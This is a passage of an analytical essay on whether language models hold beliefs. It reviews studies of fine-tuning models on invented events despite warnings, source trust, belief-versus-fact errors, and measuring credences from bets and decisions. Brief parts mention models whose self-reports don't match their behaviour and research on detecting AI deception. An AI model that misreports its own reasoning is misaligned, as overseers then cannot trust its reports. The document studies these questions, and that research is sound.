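Models know that Harry Potter isn't real, although their training data contain a lot of text in which he casts spells. This would be surprising if ordinary training ignored every sign that a story is invented. The result of the Sheeran experiment may therefore apply more to fine-tuning than to how models acquire most of their knowledge.

Fine-tuning of this kind trains the model on thousands of documents about a single invented event within a short time, and almost nothing in them contradicts the event. In pretraining, by contrast, documents about Harry Potter are mixed with encyclopedia articles, interviews and reviews that describe him as a character. Mayne and colleagues report informally that when half of the documents asserted a claim and the other half denied it within its own sentence, the model's belief in the more outlandish claims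 stayed near zero.

This helps to explain how models can identify what is fictional, but it doesn't show that they use labels to do so. Their training data may contain many direct statements that Harry Potter is a character. To test whether models use labels, researchers would need a false claim that occurs in pretraining data only with a separate warning. Retracted scientific papers come close, because publishers often just add a notice to the original text. In rough early tests, Mayne and colleagues found that a model sometimes repeated a retracted paper's conclusions but identified the paper as retracted when asked about it directly. These cases are hard to interpret because the training data may also include a copy of the paper from before the retraction.

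Models do sometimes reject claims they were fine-tuned on. One member of the team trained Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that an earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its written reasoning, then dismissed it as fiction, such as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. Adding warnings to the documents didn't noticeably increase this behaviour. The model seems to have judged the claim by how well it fitted with everything else it had learned. That is one reasonable way to sort truth from fiction, but the model didn't use the warnings, which were the most direct evidence in the documents.

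### Learning which sources to trust

People also judge claims by their source, and there is evidence that training can teach models to do something similar. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages:

1. The model saw definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random string that serves as a source label. It also saw questions and answers about the aliases, for example that xyz was a queen. Definitions with one label always fitted these answers, and definitions with another label never did.
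2. The model saw definitions of new aliases with both labels, but no questions or answers about them.

When the researchers then asked the model about the new aliases, it answered better if the definition had carried the label that was reliable in the first stage. The second stage didn't reward this difference, because both kinds of definition were equally easy to predict. So the first stage had changed how much the model learned from each kind of definition.

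*Taken out of context* (2023) reports a simpler experiment with GPT-3. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also showed which outlet was right. When TechNews was right in 75% of these cases, the model followed it on the remaining chatbots 92% of the time. When the outlets were equally reliable, it followed TechNews 60% of the time.

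There is also some evidence from models trained from scratch. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing useful text with a large amount of junk reduced how much knowledge their models stored. Marking the useful text with a special token, much like putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, made up for part of the loss. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that text counted as useful in this study because its subjects came up often, not because it agreed with other data, so a model could learn to favour such a source without learning anything about its accuracy.

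The effect that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found is small, and they used only artificial data. Definitions with a new label sometimes worked better than those with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. In their standard setup, probes of the model's activations also failed to detect which label an alias had come with. The model apparently learned more from the reliable source without keeping a record of where each claim came from. It therefore probably could not go back and discount a claim because of its source, as a person can after realizing that a story came from a gossip magazine.

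In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and replaced the random labels with "is" and "is not". The model relied more on the "is" definitions when asked directly who an alias stood for. But it didn't when asked about the person's attributes, such as the country they had lived in. So even a "not" in the same sentence doesn't always keep a model from using the claim.

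These experiments suggest why the Sheeran warnings failed. A model learned to trust a label when doing so had helped it predict other text. Taking the warnings seriously didn't make anything in the Sheeran documents easier to predict. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models have rarely met documents with such warnings and so never learned what to do with them. Their small attempt to teach this had mixed or negative results. They think a larger experiment during pretraining, with warnings about many different facts, might still work.

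Models are better at weighing sources in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when documents in a prompt disagreed, models clearly preferred the more credible source. But when asked which sources they preferred, they often gave answers that didn't match their behaviour.

### Separating what someone believes from what is true

A model with an epistemology should also be able to recognize that someone believes something without agreeing with it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) tested this with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about fact, knowledge and belief. In one of 13 tasks, a user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes. The 15 models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when X was true, but only 54.4% of the time when X was false. They scored 80.7% on the corresponding questions about other people's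 beliefs.

The published version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated this task with ten openly available models and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were still 28 percentage points less accurate for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate for false claims. Newer models were not always more accurate. Qwen 3.5 9B, from 2026, was right 63.2% of the time in one test, compared with 73.9%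 for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model of similar size. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the leading commercial models.

The errors seem to come mainly from models checking whether X is true instead of answering the question asked. In a sample of their written reasoning, models mainly did this in 42.9% of cases. When X was false, they answered correctly in only 25.1% of those cases, compared with 75.8% of the rest. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to check the facts, accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7% for "believe" and three similar expressions. When they required fact-checking, it fell to 37.2%.

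So the models can often tell a user's belief from the truth, but they tend to treat a question about the belief as a request to check the claim, and so fail to report that the user believes it. This mistake is understandable, because people rarely ask whether they believe something they have just said they believe. Almost the reverse happened with the Sheeran documents, where the models accepted a claim despite warnings that it was false.

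### The charge that models do not evaluate evidence

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models produce judgements without evaluating anything. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph of tokens, in which the model moves to a likely next token without checking whether the resulting sentence is true. They compare human judgement with a model's output in seven stages, from taking in information to weighing values, and find a fundamental difference at each one. In their view, models have no internal mechanisms for forming, holding or revising beliefs. They call it "epistemia" when plausible language replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without anyone having judged it.

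In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) compared six models' ratings of news outlets with those of experts and with judgements that people made in an experiment. They warn that delegating such judgements to models may replace reasoning with approximation based on patterns. But a model's rating of a well-known newspaper can draw on what people have written about it, and people also rely on reputation when they judge a newspaper they have never read.

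Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate, so high scores alone can't refute them. The relevant evidence is about how models reach their answers, and some of it counts against the charge. The models in Nguyen and Salim's study compared the user's claim with what they had learned in training, and telling them to do this more or less changed their answers. The model that dismissed the San Francisco earthquake considered a claim and then withdrew it. Calling this mere text generation would assume what Quattrociocchi and colleagues need to show.

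The results with warnings support a narrower criticism, that models evaluate claims poorly while learning them. If a student read 10,000 articles that each said they were invented, and then told everyone that Sheeran had won the race, we would doubt that she had evaluated what she read. People have a related weakness, since they tend to find a statement more believable after hearing it several times. But Mayne and colleagues interpret the psychological research as showing that warnings like theirs cancel this effect in people, at least in the short term.

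*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) calls the charge a sound warning based on the wrong comparison. The seven stages fit models badly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues match human emotions and goals to the computations in a network's layers, and human reasoning to the way a model combines information from its prompt. But the same layers do both, so a model has no separate stage that corresponds to reasoning. Separating training from answering is more useful, because a model that accepts the Sheeran story after training on documents can reject the same documents in a prompt.

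## Predicting a model's choices from a single degree of belief

In the Ed Sheeran experiment, the belief rate counted each answer as accepting the claim or not. But beliefs also come in degrees. A doctor may think a patient probably has kidney disease without being sure, and how sure she is affects whether she orders a test. Researchers often attribute such degrees of belief, or credences, to language models. If a model has a credence, that credence should help predict the model's choices.

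### Three ways to measure confidence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it is plausible that models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. But they doubt that any of the three usual methods reliably measures those credences.

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. But a program picks each token of the answer partly at random, so a model that answers "75%" could have given other numbers. We therefore can't equate a single answer with the model's credence.

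Another method is to ask the model 100 times who directed the film and count the answers. If 95 of them are "David Fincher", the model's credence is supposedly about 95%. But these frequencies depend on settings the user chooses, such as the temperature, T. The program divides every token's score by T before turning the scores into probabilities.

If "yes" has a probability of 70% and "no" 30% when T is 1, lowering T to 0.5 raises the probability of "yes" to 84%, and raising T to 2 reduces it to 60%, although the model's weights haven't changed. Keeling and Street suggest setting T to 1, its usual value in training, and allowing every token to be picked. This removes the distortion, but they still see no established reason why the frequencies should match a credence. For example, a person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film doesn't name someone else 30% of the time.

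The third method takes the probability of the token "Yes" after a question such as "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" Since "sure" and "absolutely" mean much the same, researchers could add their probabilities. Some probability also goes to irrelevant tokens like "triangle", so they could divide by the total for all the answers that mean yes or no:

credence = P(yes answers) / (P(yes answers) + P(no answers))

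This formula leaves out the answers "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question to begin with "Is it true that" can also change the result.

These are good reasons not to identify a credence with any one measurement. But each measurement could still be a noisy sign of a credence, and several together can be more informative than one.

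### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models many questions about the same uncertain event and tested whether a single hidden number, z, could account for all the answers. They interpret z, which lies between 0 and 1, as the model's degree of belief that the event is real. They used three domains:

- In medicine, the model read a patient profile from a US health survey. The unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
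- In the game Werewolf, players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model read part of a game, and the unknown was whether a certain player was a werewolf.
- In social science, the model read the materials for two conditions of a survey experiment. The unknown was whether the average response was higher in the first condition.

Each domain had 500 cases. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and asked each model 16 questions per case. For every question, they told the model to give its reasoning before its answer.

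| Kind of question | Number | Example for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 1 | Estimate the probability of kidney disease |
| Rough likelihood | 2 | Choose an option from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 33.3% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
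| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient |

The last three examples should all lead to the same choice. Let p be the probability that the patient has kidney disease. The bet gains 2 points with probability p and loses 1 point with probability 1 − p, so its average gain is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is positive when p is above one third. In the version with costs, the average loss is 2p without screening and 1 − p with screening, so screening is better when 2p > 1 − p, which again means p above one third. A model with a credence of 0.4 should therefore accept the bet and screen the patient under both other wordings. With a credence of 0.2, it should neither accept the bet nor screen the patient under either wording. The other bets, which gain 4, 9 or 19 points, have thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

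For each yes-or-no question, Smolin and Wilder assumed that z affects the probability P of choosing "yes" in this way:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + β × log(z / (1 − z))

They estimated α and β separately for each question and required β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The ratio of α to β determines the tipping point, the value of z at which the model chooses "yes" half the time. β determines how sharply its choices change around that point. For example, if the tipping point is one third and β is 4, the model chooses "yes" 94% of the time when z is 0.5 and 6% of the time when z is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the figures are 59% and 41%, so z barely helps to predict the choice.

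The simple formula makes this a real test, because one number could encode any behaviour if its link to the answers could take any form. But the formula doesn't fix the scale of z, so Smolin and Wilder assumed that the probabilities a model states equal z on average. That assumption relies on the kind of report that Keeling and Street distrust. If a model consistently stated probabilities that were too high, z would be too high too, but it could still rank the cases correctly.

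### How well the number predicts choices

Smolin and Wilder estimated the formulas on about 64% of the cases and tested them on another 20%. For each test case, they inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions to predict the answers about probability. They scored the predictions by how often two cases with different answers were ranked in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

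The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible formulas did not noticeably improve the predictions.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula using two of the three matched wordings and predicted choices under the third, or did the same with the three domains. They used the threshold implied by the instructions and no longer estimated a separate tipping point for each question. The predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the best models' choices, but were much less accurate for weaker models. This is better evidence that z works like a credence, because a program trained only to guess screening decisions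 from patient profiles could not predict votes in Werewolf.

For the best models, one stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance that came from using all the other answers. Chance does affect each report, as Keeling and Street say, but it evidently didn't affect these models' reports much. In weaker models, the stated probability was a considerably worse predictor.

Weaker models also showed framing effects, meaning their choices depended on which of the equivalent wordings they received. For example, they often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the matching decision without one. Smolin and Wilder note that this isn't necessarily irrational, since someone who dislikes risk may decline a slightly favourable bet. The strongest models largely lacked these effects. GPT-5.6 Terra's tipping points were closer to the instructed thresholds than those of Qwen3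 32B or Gemma 3 4B.

Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. This is plausible for a model whose choices follow z with a shifted tipping point, but less so for the weakest models, because z predicts their choices poorly under any wording.

### Branching a line of reasoning

Each of the 16 answers came from its own prompt, with its own reasoning, so the z that Smolin and Wilder infer from them describes a model's typical response to a case, not the state of any one instance. To find out whether instances differ, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain. They sampled five lines of reasoning per case and five answers to the probability question from the end of each line. This gave 750 answers for each model in each domain.

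About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on the line of reasoning behind them. For example, reasoning that focused on a patient's age might lead to answers around 0.3, while reasoning about his healthy weight might lead to answers around 0.15.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 lines of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each. Answers given after the same line of reasoning predicted each other better, sometimes much better, than answers given after different lines, though the latter still had some predictive value. So instances of a model start with similar credences about a case, presumably because they share weights, and their reasoning then makes those credences diverge. For a belief formed during a conversation, this favours treating the instance, rather than the model, as the believer.

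However, the reasoning stays in the context window, so the model may only be staying consistent with what it has already written. Researchers could test this by inserting reasoning that the model didn't write and that reaches a conclusion it would normally reject. If the model's later answers followed this reasoning as closely as they follow its own, the branching result would be better evidence of consistency with the text than of a change of mind.

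### Evidence that models are incoherent

Other studies seem to point the other way. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) measured how confident seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were about future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then told the models the market's odds and asked them to place bets. Each model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their confidence more often than not.

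Most of the models could do the arithmetic, since all but Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side in a practice bet on a fair coin. Deference to the market doesn't explain the results either. Suppose a model is 80% confident that something will happen and the market probability is 30%. Any compromise between the two is still above 30%, so the model might bet less but should still bet on "yes".

The bets did agree with each other: when Pal and colleagues changed how the models should value money, the directions of each model's bets in the two versions had a correlation of around 90%. The bets may therefore reflect something like z that the confidence questions did not measure. But the market's odds were the same in both versions, so a model that always backed the favourite would also have been consistent, whatever it believed about the event.

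Pal and colleagues found milder inconsistencies in two other experiments. In one, they gave the models a search tool that always returned the right answer, and most used it only somewhat more often when their confidence was low. In the other, a user told the models they were wrong. The models tended to defend answers they were confident in more than answers they were less sure of, but not reliably. Better-calibrated models, whose confidence more closely matched how often they were right, were hardly more consistent.

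Several 2026 papers report similar gaps:

- *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was informative, but that they kept answering when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty and declining would have been better.
- Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether the beliefs that models report could explain their decisions, and found that these reports varied with how they framed the task.
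- Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, found that models act as if they give certain features of a case priority, but have only limited ability to report which features drive their decisions.

Another kind of incoherence concerns how credences change with new evidence. Bayes' theorem gives the standard rule:

P(disease | positive test) = P(positive test | disease) × P(disease) / P(positive test)

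Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance that a patient has kidney disease. It also expects a positive test from 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. After a positive test, its credence that the patient has the disease should be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If it states 60% instead, that doesn't fit its earlier credences.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured such gaps for several ways of having a model take evidence into account. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while in others the model seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better than exact Bayesian calculation, which Chen and colleagues take to mean that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world. If the model in the example had underestimated how reliable the test is, 60% could be closer to the truth than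 31%. An update can therefore be incoherent because the model misjudged the strength of the evidence, even if its final opinion is sensible.

Coherence also seems to improve with capability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* reports that larger and more capable base models follow Bayes’ theorem more closely. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation, but that across separate conversations, models often break basic rules, for example by giving different probabilities to equivalent statements. When they answered without reasoning first, they updated inaccurately. *From Drift to Coherence* found that when a model answers the same question repeatedly, its probabilities drift at first, even without new evidence.

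### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Much of the apparent conflict exists because the studies measure different things. Smolin and Wilder's main test asks whether a model's answers rise and fall together, not whether each one is the right choice given the others. Suppose a model accepts a bet that gains 2 or loses 1 only when its credence is above 0.6. It would then decline many bets it should accept, which Pal and colleagues would count as a failure to act on its beliefs. But Smolin and Wilder could predict its choices very well by estimating a tipping point of 0.6.

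Their test also doesn't measure how well a model updates its beliefs. A model could have a definite credence about a patient and still revise it badly after a blood test. Yamin and colleagues accept that an agent can truly hold beliefs that don't fully obey the laws of probability. We usually accept that people have beliefs, even though theirs don't fully obey those laws either.

Smolin and Wilder's results are still in some tension with Pal and colleagues'. In the harder test, where Smolin and Wilder used the thresholds in the instructions, their predictions would have been worse if models had bet against their own credences. Yet the strongest models' choices remained predictable. This may be because these models are newer, or because they always reasoned first, whereas Pal and colleagues measured confidence partly by having models reply with a single letter. Reasoning seems the more promising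 explanation, because *From Prompts to Posteriors* also found inaccurate updates without reasoning, and because capability alone didn't guarantee consistency in Pal and colleagues' experiments. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the Metaculus bets, with and without reasoning, would help decide between the two explanations.

### From prediction to belief

Smolin and Wilder quote Goldstein and Lederman for the interpretationist view of what their results could show. Put as an argument, it runs as follows:

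1. A system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.
2. A credence z, together with the goals given in the prompt, predicts the strongest models' choices well.
3. So the strongest models have credences about patients, Werewolf players and experiments.

The second premise is well supported for single decisions about yes-or-no questions, but Smolin and Wilder haven't tested longer tasks. The first premise is more controversial. Smolin and Wilder don't rely on it, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

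The models' choices are only text, but so are a person's answers to a questionnaire about imaginary bets, and neither the model nor the person wins or loses anything. In a hospital system that books a test whenever a model writes "Screen", the text also has real effects. A sceptic might raise a more worrying objection, that the model may be writing what a sensible adviser would write, just as it writes Felix's lines about Uganda. The credence would then belong to the imagined adviser. An interpretationist can reply that if the model makes every choice as this adviser would, a separate opinion of its own would explain nothing more. This reply would fail if the model chose differently when using tools and making decisions that had consequences.

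A deeper objection is that predicting a system's behaviour from a belief does not show that the system has the belief. Keeling and Street distinguish two meanings of "credence". Mentalists use the word for mental states that help to cause behaviour, while behaviourists, who are common in economics, use it for quantities that one can calculate from a pattern of choices. Smolin and Wilder's results directly support only credences in the behaviourist sense, but Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models usually mean mental states. If Block's lookup machine stored a doctor's answers to all 16 questions for every possible patient, z would predict the machine's answers well, but we would naturally say that the credence was the doctor's. To show that a model has a credence in the mentalist sense, researchers could look for activations that track z, change them, and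 see whether all 16 answers shift together.

It is also unclear whether z is specifically about kidney disease. An old patient with diabetes may simply sound ill, which could raise all 16 answers even if the model has no particular opinion about kidneys. Smolin and Wilder can't rule this out with the kidney questions alone, because those questions all concern the same event. One could test for this by using the same profiles to ask about two diseases with different risk factors. If z is a credence about kidney disease, it should predict bets on that disease much better than bets on the other.

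The same choices can fit different combinations of beliefs and goals. A model that declines a favourable bet may have a low credence that it will win, or may dislike betting. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that in the worst case there may be no evidence that would settle what current models believe and want. Smolin and Wilder avoid much of this problem by stating the goals in the prompt, but this works only for models that follow those instructions.

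### A thermostat and a fitted regression

A thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees, so a single number predicts its behaviour almost perfectly. But it is a poor candidate for having beliefs, because it has only one kind of response. Saying that it believes the room is cold adds nothing to saying that it switches on below 20 degrees. Smolin and Wilder's test also wouldn't work on a thermostat, because the test needs many different answers about the same event.

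A fitted regression is a harder case. Suppose a statistician uses health records to fit a formula that calculates the probability of kidney disease from a patient's age, weight and medical history, then adds a few lines of code that compare this probability with the threshold in each of the 16 questions. The probability would predict every answer, and framing would have no effect. In the medical domain, this program would do better on the test than GPT-5.6 Terra. So passing the test in one domain can't be enough for belief unless we are willing to say that the program believes things about patients.

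An interpretationist could require success over a wider range of domains and wordings. The regression can't play Werewolf, and someone had to translate each wording of the question for it. The strongest language models handled all three domains and the different wordings from the text alone. But a programmer could add formulas for more domains, so this is a difference of degree.

Another response is that we don't need beliefs to predict the regression's answers, because we can calculate them from the formula, whereas nobody can do this by hand for a network with billions of weights. However, this seems to make belief depend on how much the observer can calculate. The interpretationist could say that the pattern in the model's choices would exist even for an observer who didn't need it to predict them. But the regression's choices show the same pattern.

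One could also accept that the regression has a very thin kind of credence, like the generalized attitudes Chalmers attributes to thermostats. Smolin and Wilder's results would then show that strong language models have at least this thin credence, which is less than most people mean by belief.

Representationalists can't easily dismiss the regression either, since it has an internal number that carries information about the disease and causes all 16 answers. But it has no way to combine this number with other beliefs. A doctor who thinks a patient has kidney disease will also warn the patient about certain painkillers, ask about family history and be surprised by a normal blood test. If the z that Smolin and Wilder inferred from a model's bets also predicted whether the model did these things, the comparison with a regression would be much less convincing.
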